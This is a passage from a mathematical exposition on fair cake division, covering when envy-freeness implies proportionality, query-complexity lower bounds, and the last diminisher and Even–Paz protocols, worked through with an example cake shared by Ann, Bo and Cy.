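A useful converse therefore also needs an upper limit on the value of the other pieces. If agent i's piece is worth at least 1/n − ε to her and no other piece is worth more than M to her, her envy is at most M − 1/n + ε (own derivation). For example, in an ε-perfect allocation, every agent values every piece within ε of 1/n, so M is 1/n + ε and the allocation is 2ε-envy-free. The factor of 2 is necessary because an agent may value her own piece at 1/n − ε and another's at 1/n + ε.

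The factor disappears if the allocation is also exactly proportional, since each agent then values their own piece at 1/n or more. Mehra and Psomas give a bounded protocol for complete allocations that are both proportional and ε-perfect, and these are therefore ε-envy-free. But envy-freeness requires much less than near-perfection. The envy-free division of the example cake is far from perfect, since Ann values Cy's piece at 0.06, about 0.27 below 1/3. This creates no envy because she values her own piece more.

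When pieces must be connected, the position of an agent's own piece can limit how much she values any other piece. Barman and Kulkarni consider an interval that is worth at least 1/4 to an agent and has at most 1/2 of the cake's value on either side. If she gets this interval, every other connected piece lies entirely on one side of it and is worth at most 1/2 to her. Her envy is therefore at most 1/4, regardless of how many other agents there are or how they divide the rest. A piece worth 1/4 at the left end of the cake does not guarantee this, because one other agent could get the remaining 3/4.

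### Transferring lower bounds

If no allocation can give every agent a certain share, then no allocation can meet an envy bound that would guarantee that share. Yuen and Suksompong use this argument for cakes shaped like networks. Suppose that three roads of equal length meet at a junction, and two agents who value every stretch equally must each receive a connected piece. One of them gets at most one road, worth 1/3 of the cake. By the multiplicative bound, an α-envy-free allocation between two agents gives each of them at least α/(1 + α). This can't exceed 1/3 here, so α can be at most 1/2.

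A protocol that always finds a complete ε-envy-free allocation also finds an ε-proportional one, with no further queries. So ε-envy-free division requires at least as many queries as ε-proportional division, provided that the same kinds of query and the same limits on cutting apply to both.

Brânzei and Nisan prove a lower bound for queries with a limited number of possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. They fix the number of agents, allow the protocol at most C cuts, and assume that value is not too concentrated, so that an interval of length d is worth at most D·d to any agent, for some constant D. Under these conditions, ε-proportional division takes Ω(log 1/ε) queries, meaning at least a constant times log(1/ε) for small ε.

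The proof starts by counting the allocations that a protocol can produce. If the protocol asks at most q queries and each has at most b answers, there are at most b^q sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one allocation with at most C cuts, so together they use at most C·b^q different cut points. If that number is too small, Brânzei and Nisan can construct a valuation that makes all these allocations fail when each of the n agents has it.

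The construction starts with a whole number R that has no common factor with n and is small enough that 1/(nR) is greater than ε. The possible cut points divide the cake into intervals. Each interval gets a value close to its length, rounded down to a multiple of 1/R, and the longest interval also gets the value left over from the rounding. If there are fewer than about √R cut points, the longest interval can take this extra value without becoming too valuable for its length.

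Every piece the protocol can hand out is now worth a multiple of 1/R. Since R and n have no common factor, every multiple of 1/R differs from 1/n by at least 1/(nR). The agents' values add up to 1, so at least one agent gets less than 1/n, and she falls short by more than ε. For example, with two agents and R = 5, a piece can be worth 0.4 or 0.6 but not 0.5, so at least one agent is 0.1 or more short of 1/2.

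A successful protocol therefore needs at least about √R possible cut points. For a fixed number of agents, R can be on the order of 1/ε, so C·b^q must be at least on the order of 1/√ε. Taking logarithms gives the lower bound on q. For yes-or-no questions, this bound rises by one question each time ε is divided by four.

The limits on value and cuts are both necessary. If agents can concentrate all their value in an arbitrarily short interval, that value can lie in an interval that contains none of the protocol's possible cut points. One agent then gets everything of value, and no finite number of questions with finitely many answers can prevent this. If the number of cuts can grow as ε shrinks, the referee may not need to ask anything. Brânzei and Nisan divide the cake into about 1/ε² equal intervals and give each one to a random agent. With high probability, the allocation is ε-perfect,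 and therefore ε-proportional and 2ε-envy-free.

With the limits in place, ε-envy-free division also takes Ω(log 1/ε) queries, because approximate envy-freeness implies approximate proportionality. This bound doesn't apply to Robertson–Webb queries, because an agent can answer those with any real number, and a single real number can contain unlimited information. In that model, exact proportionality takes on the order of n log n queries, according to Brânzei and Nisan's work on query complexity, so the number of queries needed for approximate proportionality doesn't keep growing as ε shrinks.

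When answers are limited, both criteria can also be met with communication that grows logarithmically in 1/ε. Each agent rounds her valuation to a grid of about 1/ε cells and can then answer any Robertson–Webb query about the rounded valuation with a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε). The referee runs an exact protocol on the rounded valuations. Bounded protocols exist for both proportional and envy-free division, so for a fixed number of agents the number of rounds doesn't depend on ε. At this level of detail, the two criteria need the same amount of communication, and any difference must come from how that amount depends on the number of agents. Requiring connected pieces changes the comparison, because Mackenzie and Suzuki prove that ε-envy-free division among seven or more agents then takes a number of Robertson–Webb queries that grows as a power of 1/ε.

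## The assumptions the implication needs

Suppose agent i envies nobody by more than ε, and let S_i stand for the sum of her values for all n pieces. Adding up her comparisons gives

v_i(A_i) ≥ S_i/n − (n − 1)ε/n.

This holds for any valuation and any allocation, complete or not. Completeness and additivity matter only because together they make S_i equal to 1. S_i can be smaller if the allocation leaves out part of the cake, or if the pieces are worth less separately than together.

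### Leftover cake

If nobody gets anything, nobody envies anybody, S_i is 0, and the bound guarantees nothing. More generally, suppose that valuations are additive and the residue is worth r to agent i. The pieces are then worth 1 − r to her, so

v_i(A_i) ≥ (1 − r)/n − (n − 1)ε/n.

Leaving out cake worth r therefore lowers her guaranteed share by only r/n.

Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy throw away the lemon part of the example cake. They cut the chocolate and the vanilla into three equal strips each, and everyone takes one strip of each flavour. Each agent values the three pieces equally, so nobody envies anyone. An agent who values the lemon at r gets a piece worth (1 − r)/3 to them. Ann, Bo and Cy value the lemon at 0.06, 0.20 and 0.50, so their pieces are worth about 0.31, 0.27 and 0.17 to them. Ann is only about 0.02 below the proportional share of 1/3, but Cy gets only half of that share.

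The implication doesn't need strict completeness. Aziz and Ye (2013), in *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations*, require only that every part of the cake that somebody wants goes to someone. Ann's guarantee needs even less. Since r is her own value for the residue, a missing part that she values at zero doesn't weaken her guarantee, however much Cy values it.

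The same reasoning works for any group of agents, because their pieces together make up a smaller cake. If an agent envies nobody, her piece is worth at least 1/k of her value for everything held by any group of k agents that includes her. Garg and Sharma (2025) prove this, among other implications, in *Exploring Relations among Fairness Notions in Discrete Fair Division*. In the envy-free division of the example cake, Ann and Bo together hold all the chocolate and vanilla, which is worth 0.94 to Ann, and her piece is worth half of that.

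When valuations are additive, an allocation is envy-free exactly when it is proportional within every pair of agents, because envy-freeness and proportionality are equivalent for two agents. Ordinary proportionality applies this test only to the full group of n agents.

### When the parts don't add up to the whole

For a complete allocation, the proof needs S_i to be at least 1. Subadditive valuations guarantee this, but superadditive ones do not, because under them two disjoint pieces are together worth at least the sum of their separate values. Superadditivity is common when people need a lot of something before it becomes useful.

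Suppose two agents both have the valuation v(X) = |X|², where |X| is the total length of the piece X. If each gets half the cake, neither envies the other, but each half is worth only 1/4. The two values sum to S_i = 1/2, so the bound gives exactly 1/4. No other cut would help, because one of the two pieces always has length at most 1/2 and is therefore worth at most 1/4, as the online proof *PROP cake division doesn't exist for supermodular valuations* shows. With n such agents, equal pieces are worth 1/n² each, so ten agents would each get a hundredth of the cake's value instead of a tenth.

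The buyer who needs a strip of land wide enough to build on can do even worse. Suppose a plot is worthless to him unless it covers more than 60 percent of the land, and its value then rises linearly to 1 for all of it. If two such buyers each get half the land, neither envies the other, but both have plots that are worthless to them. A proportional share, worth 1/2, would take 80 percent of the land, so only one of them could have it.

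The loss can be measured for a particular allocation. Let s = 1 − S_i be the amount by which the whole cake is worth more to agent i than the sum of its pieces. Then (own derivation)

v_i(A_i) ≥ (1 − s)/n − (n − 1)ε/n,

so s enters the bound in the same way as the value of a residue. If s is negative, as it can be for subadditive valuations, the guarantee rises above the usual one.

To get a bound before anyone has cut the cake, suppose that joining two disjoint pieces never adds more than δ to the sum of their values for agent i. Joining n pieces takes n − 1 steps, so S_i is at least 1 − (n − 1)δ, and (own derivation)

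v_i(A_i) ≥ 1/n − (n − 1)(ε + δ)/n.

A shortfall of δ from subadditivity thus lowers the bound on her piece's value by as much as an extra envy tolerance of δ. When value is length squared, joining pieces of lengths x and y adds 2xy, which is at most 1/2. With δ = 1/2, the bound is 1/4 for two agents, which is exact. For three agents it falls to 0, although equal thirds are worth 1/9 each. The estimate allows 1/2 for each of the two joins, but joining the thirds adds only 2/9 and then 4/9. Measuring s for the actual allocation avoids this overestimate, though it requires agent i's values for all the pieces.

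Subadditive valuations describe people who get less and less out of each additional slice. Envy-freeness still implies proportionality under these valuations, but the converse fails, even for two agents. If both agents have the valuation v(X) = √|X|, each values a quarter of the cake at 1/2. Giving one agent a quarter and the other the rest is therefore proportional, but the first agent values the other piece at about 0.87 and envies it by 0.37. Equal halves would be worth about 0.71 to each agent, above the 1/2 that proportionality requires.

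The limit of 1 − 2/n on envy under proportionality also changes, rising to 1 − 1/n if valuations are only subadditive but no piece is worth more than the whole cake (own derivation). For example, suppose two people share a cake, and the value one of them places on a piece rises evenly with its size until it reaches half the cake, which is worth as much to her as the whole. If she gets a quarter and the other person gets three quarters, she values her piece at 1/2 and the other at 1. Her envy is 1/2, whereas proportionality would rule out envy between two people if valuations were additive.

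The premise that agent i envies nobody can also be weaker. The online proof *MEFS implies PROP for subadditive valuations* requires only that her piece be worth at least as much to her as her piece in some complete allocation in which she envies nobody. That other piece is worth at least 1/n to her, so her actual piece is too. For example, Ann envies Bo when she has only the vanilla, which is worth 0.34 to her. She still meets the weaker condition, because in a perfect division she would envy nobody and her piece would be worth 1/3 to her.

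For complete allocations, the implications are as follows:

| Valuations | Two agents | Three or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each criterion implies the other | Envy-free implies proportional |
| Subadditive | Envy-free implies proportional | Envy-free implies proportional |
| Superadditive | Proportional implies envy-free | Neither implies the other |
| No restriction | Neither implies the other | Neither implies the other |

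With two agents and superadditive valuations, an agent who values her own piece at 1/2 or more values the other piece at 1/2 or less, so proportionality implies envy-freeness. With three agents, equal thirds under the squared valuation are envy-free but not proportional. Proportionality doesn't imply envy-freeness either, since additive valuations are superadditive and Ann's vanilla example is therefore a counterexample.

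There is one exception for three or more agents. Garg and Sharma show that proportionality implies envy-freeness if all agents have the same superadditive valuation, just as it does if they all have the same additive one. But in the superadditive case a proportional allocation may not exist, as with the squared valuation.

The proof considers one agent at a time. An agent with a subadditive valuation who envies nobody therefore has a proportional share, even if the other agents' valuations are not subadditive, as when they are all builders who need large plots.

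### Chores and mixed cakes

People also divide things they would rather not have, such as cleaning or night shifts. Let c_i(X) be the cost of the piece X to agent i, where costs are additive and nonnegative and the whole job costs 1. She is free of envy if c_i(A_i) ≤ c_i(A_j) for every j, and her share is proportional if it costs her at most 1/n. If she envies nobody by more than ε, the usual sum gives (own derivation)

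c_i(A_i) ≤ 1/n + (n − 1)ε/n.

This is the earlier bound with v_i = −c_i. With three agents and ε = 0.03, each agent does at most 1/3 + 0.02 of the work, by their own measure.

Unlike the proof for goods, the proof for chores does not need a complete allocation, although the agents need one to get the work done. If they leave some work undone, and that work has disutility r for agent i, the first term of the bound falls from 1/n to (1 − r)/n. An envy-free allocation of chores is therefore proportional even when it is incomplete. For example, an allocation in which nobody does anything is both envy-free and proportional.

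The requirement on sums also reverses, so the burdens of the separate pieces must add up to no more than the burden of the whole. This is true of tiring work, where each additional hour is harder than the last. It may fail for work that takes a long time to set up. Suppose the whole job has length 1 and the burden of a piece is the square root of its length. Two equal halves then have a burden of about 0.71 each. Neither worker envies the other, but each bears more than half the burden of the whole job.

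In a mixed cake, some parts have positive value and others negative value, and agents may disagree about which are which. The sum works for either sign. If agent i's total value is T, and her valuation is additive, an ε-envy-free complete allocation gives her at least

T/n − (n − 1)ε/n.

An agent with a negative T can set it to −1, but one with T = 0 has no natural scale.

Even when T is 1, a tolerance of ε may be stricter than it looks. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) measures ε in units of net value, and a net value of 1 can be the difference between very large positive and negative parts. If a building site offers benefits of 100 and clean-up costs of 99, ε = 0.01 is a hundredth of the net value but only a ten-thousandth of the benefits.

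If values can be negative, proportionality also no longer limits envy. Suppose one of three agents values her own piece at 1/3, a second piece at 5 and the third at about −4.33. The total is 1, so her share is proportional, but she envies the holder of the second piece by about 4.67. If no part of the cake had negative value, her envy could be at most 1/3.

The multiplicative definition needs more repair. For a good cake, α-envy-freeness requires v_i(A_i) ≥ α·v_i(A_j). If both values are negative costs, the same formula becomes c_i(A_i) ≤ α·c_i(A_j). With α = 1/2, each agent would have to do at most half as much as every other agent, by her own measure. Two agents with the same costs can't both do this unless the work costs them nothing. The intended relaxation divides by α instead:

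c_i(A_i) ≤ c_i(A_j)/α.

Farhadi and Hajiaghayi cover both signs with a single condition:

v_i(A_j) − v_i(A_i) ≤ (1 − α)·max(|v_i(A_i)|, |v_i(A_j)|).

Agent i's envy of another agent may be at most a fraction 1 − α of the larger of her values for their two pieces, in absolute value. This is the usual condition for cake when both values are positive, and for chores when both are negative. If her own piece has negative value and the other has positive value, the difference between them is larger than either absolute value, so the condition fails for every permitted α.

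The last case is useful for proving a bound. Suppose agent i's total is 1. At least one piece must have positive value for her, so her own must too. Every piece is then worth at most v_i(A_i)/α to her, and the sum gives

v_i(A_i) ≥ α/(α + n − 1),

exactly as for a good cake.

For chores with a total cost of 1, suppose agent i's own work costs her x. Every other agent's work would cost her at least αx, so x + (n − 1)αx ≤ 1, and therefore (own derivation)

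c_i(A_i) ≤ 1/(1 + (n − 1)α).

With three agents and α = 1/2, nobody does more than half of the work. Similarly, if an agent values the whole of a mixed cake at −1, her piece is worth at least −1/2 to her. If she values the whole cake at zero, her piece is worth at least zero for any α, because if it were negative, all the other pieces would have to be negative too, which would make her total negative. She then has her full proportional share, even though the allocation is only approximately envy-free.

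These bounds apply once the agents have such an allocation. Finding one for a mixed cake is much harder, because Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that with three or more agents, the expected number of queries has no upper bound that holds for all mixed cakes.

### Unequal entitlements

Heirs or business partners may have rights to different fractions of the cake. Let w_i be agent i's entitlement, where all entitlements are positive and add up to 1. Her share is proportional if v_i(A_i) ≥ w_i. Comparing whole pieces would no longer be appropriate, because someone entitled to 60 percent of an estate shouldn't have to settle for a piece that is merely as good as that of someone entitled to 10 percent. Garg and Sharma therefore compare value per unit of entitlement. Agent i does not envy agent j if

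v_i(A_i)/w_i ≥ v_i(A_j)/w_j.

We prove the implication by multiplying each of these inequalities by w_j and adding them up over all n agents. The weights sum to 1, so the left side is v_i(A_i)/w_i. The right side is S_i, which is at least 1 when the allocation is complete and the valuation is subadditive. Hence v_i(A_i) ≥ w_i.

The definition is simple to interpret when the entitlements are multiples of a common fraction. Suppose Ann is entitled to half the cake and Bo and Cy to a quarter each. We can count Ann as two people with the same tastes and find an ordinary envy-free division among four people. Bo values each of Ann's two pieces at no more than his own, so he values them together at no more than twice his own, which is the most the weighted condition allows. If the common fraction is small, this method may need many imaginary people and many queries.

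The approximate version depends on how ε is scaled. Agent i can first scale agent j's piece to her own entitlement and then allow a tolerance in cake value:

v_i(A_i) ≥ (w_i/w_j)·v_i(A_j) − ε for all j ≠ i.

Rearranging this for v_i(A_j) and adding up gives (own derivation)

v_i(A_i) ≥ w_i − (1 − w_i)ε,

which is the basic bound when w_i = 1/n. Alternatively, the tolerance can apply to value per unit of entitlement:

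v_i(A_i)/w_i ≥ v_i(A_j)/w_j − ε for all j ≠ i.

The bound is then (own derivation)

v_i(A_i) ≥ w_i − w_i(1 − w_i)ε.

For three agents and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed shares are:

| Entitlement | ε in cake value | ε per unit of entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5800 | 0.5880 |
| 0.30 | 0.2650 | 0.2895 |
| 0.10 | 0.0550 | 0.0955 |

The agent with the smallest entitlement may lose 45 percent of her share under a tolerance in cake value, but only 4.5 percent under a tolerance per unit of entitlement. The second condition protects her more because it allows her an envy of only 0.005 in cake value. With equal entitlements, the two conditions are the same if the per-unit tolerance is n times the other.

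A multiplicative tolerance avoids the choice of scale. If v_i(A_i)/w_i is at least α times v_i(A_j)/w_j for every j, the corresponding bound is (own derivation)

v_i(A_i) ≥ α·w_i/(α·w_i + 1 − w_i) ≥ α·w_i.

Everyone therefore gets at least a fraction α of her entitlement, however small it is.

For two agents, the converse, that proportionality implies envy-freeness, also holds with unequal entitlements. The online proof *PROP implies EF for n=2* covers superadditive valuations, and therefore additive ones. If agent 1 values her own piece at w_1 or more, she values the other piece at no more than 1 − w_1 = w_2. Her piece is then worth at least 1 to her per unit of entitlement and the other piece at most 1, so she does not envy agent 2.

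### Nonatomic valuations and connected pieces

The proof does not use nonatomicity, so it applies to the cake with a cherry worth 0.6 to each of two people. No proportional division of that cake exists, so no envy-free division exists either. The approximate bound also limits how small the envy can be. Each person must get at least 1/2 − ε/2, but whoever does not get the cherry gets at most 0.4, so ε must be at least 0.2. Giving one person the cherry and the other everything else achieves this minimum. For a single indivisible item that both people value at 1, the minimum is 1.

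Nonatomicity excludes such cases and helps to ensure that an envy-free division exists. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* mentions two existence proofs for additive valuations. In 1961, Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier used Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which implies that, for nonatomic valuations, some part of the cake is worth exactly 1/n to every agent. Repeating the argument on the rest leads to a perfect division. Francis Su's 1999 proof uses Sperner's lemma, a result about labelling the corners of small triangles, and gives each agent a connected piece. Neither proof gives a procedure for finding an exact envy-free division.

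Requiring connected pieces only rules out some allocations. Any complete envy-free allocation that remains is still proportional, by the same sum, but showing that at least one remains requires a separate proof.

The existence of envy-free divisions doesn't depend on additivity. According to *Fair Division Beyond Monotone Valuations* (Barman and Verma, 2025), Su's result covers nonnegative valuations under mild conditions. Envy-free divisions therefore exist for the superadditive valuations above, but they don't provide proportional shares.

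Barman and Verma extend the result to cakes with "burnt" parts, which have negative value. They prove that a connected envy-free division exists if every valuation is continuous and subadditive and no agent values the whole cake negatively. The implication then shows that a connected proportional division exists under the same conditions (own derivation). Subadditivity matters for existence here. For more general valuations of burnt cakes, where an agent's value for a piece may depend on how the rest is divided, earlier work guarantees an envy-free division only if the number of agents is a prime power, such as four or five but not six.

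For indivisible goods, a weaker form of the implication holds under a stronger assumption. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if any agent's envy of another disappears when she ignores some good in the other's bundle. It is proportional up to one good if every agent has 1/n of the total value or could reach it by adding one good to her bundle. *Computing Approximately Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Andersen, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves that the first property implies the second for submodular valuations, meaning that a good adds no more value to a bundle than to any smaller bundle inside it. Subadditivity is enough for two agents but not for three. In the paper's counterexample, three agents share seven goods, and each agent values one or two goods at 2 and any larger number k at k. One agent gets a single good and the others get three each. If she ignores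 a good in either of the other bundles, she values the rest at 2, the same as her own. But adding a second good to her bundle would leave its value at 2, below her proportional share of 7/3. Unequal entitlements can break the implication even for additive valuations. Garg and Sharma consider seven identical goods worth 1 each and entitlements of 7/12, 5/24 and 5/24. Giving the agents three, two and two goods is envy-free up to one good, but one more good would bring the first agent only to 4, below her proportional share of about 4.08.

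## Protocols that guarantee every agent 1/n

Simple protocols find a proportional division for any number of agents when valuations are additive and nonatomic and entitlements are equal. The classic protocols divide both the cake and the group in steps. Whenever k agents are left to share a part of the cake, each of them values that part at k/n or more. Arndt and colleagues call this the abundance condition. It holds at the start because all n agents share a cake that each values at 1. When an agent has a part to herself, k is 1, so she values her part at 1/n or more.

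### Last diminisher

Steinhaus had a method for three people but couldn't extend it to four, according to Macmillan's *Cake-Division Procedures*, so he passed the problem on to Banach and Knaster. In their protocol, now known as last diminisher, the agents take turns in a fixed order. The first cuts a slice of any size. Each of the others may then trim the slice, and any trimmings go back to the cake. Whoever cut or trimmed the slice last takes it and leaves. The remaining agents start again with the rest of the cake, and the last two use cut-and-choose.

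The guarantee comes from a strategy that any agent can follow, not from these rules, in which 1/n does not appear. The agent cuts slices worth exactly 1/n to her and trims any slice she values more highly until it is worth 1/n.

To see why this works, suppose that k agents remain and that she values the rest of the cake at k/n or more. If she takes the slice, she gets 1/n. If someone else takes it, it is worth at most 1/n to her, because she would have trimmed anything larger and later trimming can only have made it smaller. What remains for the other k − 1 agents is then worth at least

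k/n − 1/n = (k − 1)/n

to her, so the condition still holds in the next round. If she is one of the last two, she values the rest at 2/n or more, and cut-and-choose gives her at least half of it.

In 1961, Dubins and Spanier replaced the trimming with a knife that moves from left to right, as in the 1/3-envy-free algorithm for connected pieces. The first agent to call "stop" gets everything to the left of the knife, the others continue with the rest, and the last agent takes what is left. An agent who calls as soon as the slice is worth 1/n to her is guaranteed at least 1/n, by the same argument as before. The agents still waiting always value the rest highly enough to continue, so the cake can't run out as it could when agents called at 1/3.

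Hill and Morrison (2008), in *Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division*, say that the moving knife requires values to be nonnegative, additive and continuous in the direction the knife moves. The last condition is easy to miss on a cake with more than one dimension. They describe a square cake, seen from the side, on which everyone values only the thin layer of frosting along the top edge. No single point has any value, but if a horizontal knife moves down from the top, everyone calls "stop" at the same moment and one person gets all the frosting. The frosting is indivisible for this knife, like the cherry. Moving the knife at another angle solves the problem, and for any nonatomic valuations, a direction chosen at random works with probability 1.

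A moving knife in effect asks every agent a continuous stream of questions. Acharya and de Raaij replace it with one cut query per agent and round. If the rest of the cake starts at s, the referee asks every remaining agent i for Cut_i(s, 1/n) and gives the slice to the agent with the leftmost mark. This takes n queries in the first round, n − 1 in the second and so on down to 2, for a total of

n + (n − 1) + ... + 2 = n(n + 1)/2 − 1.

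Brandl and Mackenzie (2026) count one more query in *Dividing a Cake for the Irrationally Entitled* because they also query the last agent. Either way, the number of queries grows in proportion to n². Only n − 1 of the marks become cuts.

### Even–Paz

Last diminisher is slow because every remaining agent answers a query in each round but only one of them leaves. In 1984, Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a protocol that splits the group in half instead. With four agents, each marks the point that halves the cake by her own valuation. The referee cuts at the second mark from the left. The two agents with the leftmost marks repeat the procedure on the left part, and the other two repeat it on the right part.

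The same steps work for any group size and need not split the group evenly. Suppose k agents share the interval [s, t], and the referee wants to send m of them to the left, where m is between 1 and k − 1.

1. Each agent i marks the point z_i at which [s, z_i] is worth a fraction m/k of her value for [s, t].
2. The referee cuts at the m-th mark from the left, z*.
3. The m agents with the leftmost marks share [s, z*], and the other k − m share [z*, t]. If marks coincide, the referee can break the tie in any way.

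Even–Paz sets m to k/2, rounded down if k is odd. The proof of proportionality is by induction and covers every choice of m. Assume that each of the k agents values [s, t] at k/n or more. The mark of an agent who goes left is at or before the cut, so

v_i([s, z*]) ≥ v_i([s, z_i]) = (m/k)·v_i([s, t]) ≥ m/n.

The mark of an agent who goes right is at or after the cut, so

v_i([z*, t]) ≥ v_i([z_i, t]) = ((k − m)/k)·v_i([s, t]) ≥ (k − m)/n.

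Both new groups therefore satisfy the abundance condition. Each is smaller than the group that was split, so the process ends with single agents, each of whom has a connected piece worth at least 1/n to her.

Setting m = 1 every time gives a version of the moving-knife protocol in which agents aim for 1/k of what remains instead of 1/n of the whole cake. *Divide-and-conquer* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2010) also describes the Dubins–Spanier rule this way. Using this target can only help the later agents, who may think the earlier ones took less than their share.

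The choice of m greatly affects the number of queries. If n is a power of two, repeated halving leaves each agent alone in a group after log₂ n rounds, and every agent takes part in each round. Acharya and de Raaij use one evaluation query and one cut query per agent per round, for a total of 2n·log₂ n. Other group sizes need ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. For example, seven agents first split into groups of three and four, then into groups of one, two, two and two, and the three pairs split in the third round. The agents make 7 + 7 + 6 = 20 marks, compared with 27 under last diminisher.

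Arndt and colleagues note that Even–Paz does not need evaluation queries. One way to avoid them is to measure every mark from the left end of the cake (own derivation). When a agents have already gone to the left of the current group, the referee asks each agent i in the group for Cut_i(0, (a + m)/n). With four agents, all four first mark 1/2. The left pair then marks 1/4 and the right pair marks 3/4, which makes eight queries. An agent in the right pair values everything before the first cut at 1/2 or less, so whichever side of the 3/4 cut she gets is worth at least 1/4 to her. The same argument works for larger groups.

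The totals for the three methods are:

| Agents | Last diminisher | Even–Paz with evaluations | Even–Paz without evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 35 | 48 | 24 |
| 16 | 135 | 128 | 64 |
| 64 | 2,079 | 768 | 384 |
| 1,024 | 524,799 | 20,480 | 10,240 |

When evaluations are included in the count, Even–Paz uses more queries than last diminisher for four or eight agents, but about a twenty-fifth as many for 1,024. Every deterministic protocol needs at least on the order of n log n queries, although randomisation or a different way of counting can reduce the number of marks, as the next section explains.

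### The example cake

With Ann, Bo and Cy, k = 3, so Even–Paz sends one agent to the left in the first round. Each agent marks the point where the cake to its left is worth 1/3 of the whole to them. Ann marks 0.185, Bo marks 0.222, and Cy, who values chocolate less, marks 0.481. The referee cuts at Ann's mark, and she gets [0, 0.185], which is worth exactly 1/3 to her.

Bo values the rest of the cake at 0.722 and Cy values it at 0.889, so both think that more than two thirds of the value is left for the two of them. They now mark the points that halve it. Bo's mark is at 0.488 and Cy's at 0.704. The referee cuts at Bo's mark, so Bo gets [0.185, 0.488] and Cy gets [0.488, 1]. The agents value the pieces as follows:

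| | Ann's piece | Bo's piece | Cy's piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.333 | 0.424 | 0.243 |
| Bo | 0.278 | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| Cy | 0.111 | 0.228 | 0.661 |

Everyone has at least 1/3, but Ann envies Bo by about 0.09 because Bo's piece contains the rest of the chocolate and nearly half of the vanilla, the flavours Ann wants.

Ann gets the minimum because she left first and the cut was at her own mark. If the referee works from the right-hand end instead, Cy leaves first, with [0.778, 1] (own calculation). Ann then gets 0.480, Bo 0.467 and Cy 0.333. Cy values Bo's piece at 0.507 and is now the envious agent. The protocol is proportional in both directions, but changing the direction reduces the value Cy receives by about half.

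Brams and colleagues cut between two neighbouring marks so that no one is held to exactly 1/n. In the first round, any cut between 0.185 and 0.222 leaves Ann with at least a third, and Bo and Cy with at least two thirds to share. If the referee cuts halfway between the relevant marks in both rounds, Ann gets 0.367, Bo 0.439 and Cy 0.555 (own calculation). All three now have more than 1/3, but Ann's envy of Bo rises to 0.144 despite her larger share, because the second cut moves right and gives Bo most of the vanilla.

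### Why the parts are independent

Ann's share stays proportional however Bo and Cy divide the rest, so once she leaves, the referee doesn't need to know how she values different parts of the cake to the right of 0.185. In a larger group, the agents on each side of a cut can divide their part without knowing how the other side divides theirs, so the two groups can work at the same time. With 1,024 agents, Even–Paz finishes in ten rounds, whereas last diminisher takes 1,023.

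Envy-freeness doesn't allow this, because whether Ann envies Bo depends on where the second cut falls, and the protocol never asks her about that.

Splitting limits how many others an agent can envy. Suppose a cut puts agent i in the left group. She values the right part at no more than the right group's proportional share of the cake being split, so at least one agent in that group gets a piece she values at no more than an equal share of that cake. Her own final piece is worth at least an equal share to her, so she doesn't envy that agent. Every round she takes part in therefore rules out at least one agent she could envy.

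An agent who leaves last diminisher after the first round may envy n − 2 others, the most that proportionality allows. Under the halving protocol, every agent takes part in at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ rounds, so she can envy at most n − 1 − ⌊log₂ n⌋ others. Brams and colleagues prove this bound and show that no other rule for choosing m gives a smaller one. The maximum falls from eight to six with ten agents, but only from 1,022 to 1,013 with 1,024 agents. The argument requires agents to mark fractions of what remains to their group, so it doesn't cover the version that measures every mark from the left end.

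### Truthful agents and liars

The induction uses only agent i's own marks. If the referee sends her left, the cut is at or beyond her mark, and if he sends her right, it is at or before her mark. This is true whatever the others answer, even if they coordinate, so an agent who answers truthfully always gets at least 1/n.

A liar might still disrupt the protocol by giving answers that no valuation could produce. For example, Bo could mark 0.222 as the end of his first third and then claim that the smaller piece [0, 0.185] is worth half the cake to him. Arndt and colleagues describe the standard remedy, in which the referee chooses a valuation that fits all of Bo's earlier answers and uses it in his place for the rest of the protocol. Bo may end up with a piece he dislikes, but the truthful agents keep their guarantee.

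As with cut-and-choose, this guarantee doesn't make truth-telling the best strategy. If Ann knows the others' valuations, she can place her first mark just short of Bo's, at 0.222. She still leaves first, but with a piece worth almost 0.40 to her instead of 0.333. She can do even better by marking beyond 0.222 and letting Bo leave first. Cy then halves the rest at 0.711. If Ann places her second mark just short of that, she gets nearly everything between 0.222 and 0.711, worth almost 0.548 to her (own calculation).

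These lies are risky if Ann is wrong about the others. Suppose she marks 0.22 but Bo marks 0.20. Bo leaves with a piece that she values at 0.36. If she is honest from then on, she is guaranteed only half of the rest, which is worth 0.32 to her. Being honest from the start would have guaranteed her 1/3.

Brams and colleagues call their protocol "truth-inducing" because it guarantees a proportional share only to truthful agents. This property does little to distinguish it from other protocols. Hill and Morrison had already objected to a similar claim by the same three authors about another procedure, because a liar risks getting less than 1/n under practically any procedure. In their example, two people both report that they value the cake uniformly, when each actually values only one part of it. A procedure that relies only on the reports may give each of them the part that the other wants,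 so both get nothing of value. Whether this risk deters agents from lying depends on how much they know about the others and how cautious they are.

Brânzei and Miltersen, in *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting*, study deterministic protocols with Robertson–Webb queries in which no agent can gain by lying. They show that, under mild technical conditions, such a protocol can't be proportional. With two agents, it gives the whole cake to the same agent every time, and with more than two, someone always gets nothing. Menon and Larson, in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, prove that even a deterministic mechanism that asks for complete valuations can't be both immune to lying and even approximately proportional if it must not waste cake that somebody wants. Brânzei and Miltersen also give randomised protocols that produce approximately fair allocations and in which no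 agent can raise her expected value by lying.

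## The minimum number of queries and cuts for proportionality

Even–Paz gives each of n agents a proportional share with about n·log₂ n cut queries. Gasarch (2026), in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, distinguishes the total number of queries from the number of cut queries. No deterministic protocol can improve on Even–Paz by more than a constant factor in total queries, but one that Arndt and colleagues posted in June 2026 does so in cut queries. It uses O(n) cut queries, meaning at most a constant times n, together with O(n²) evaluations.

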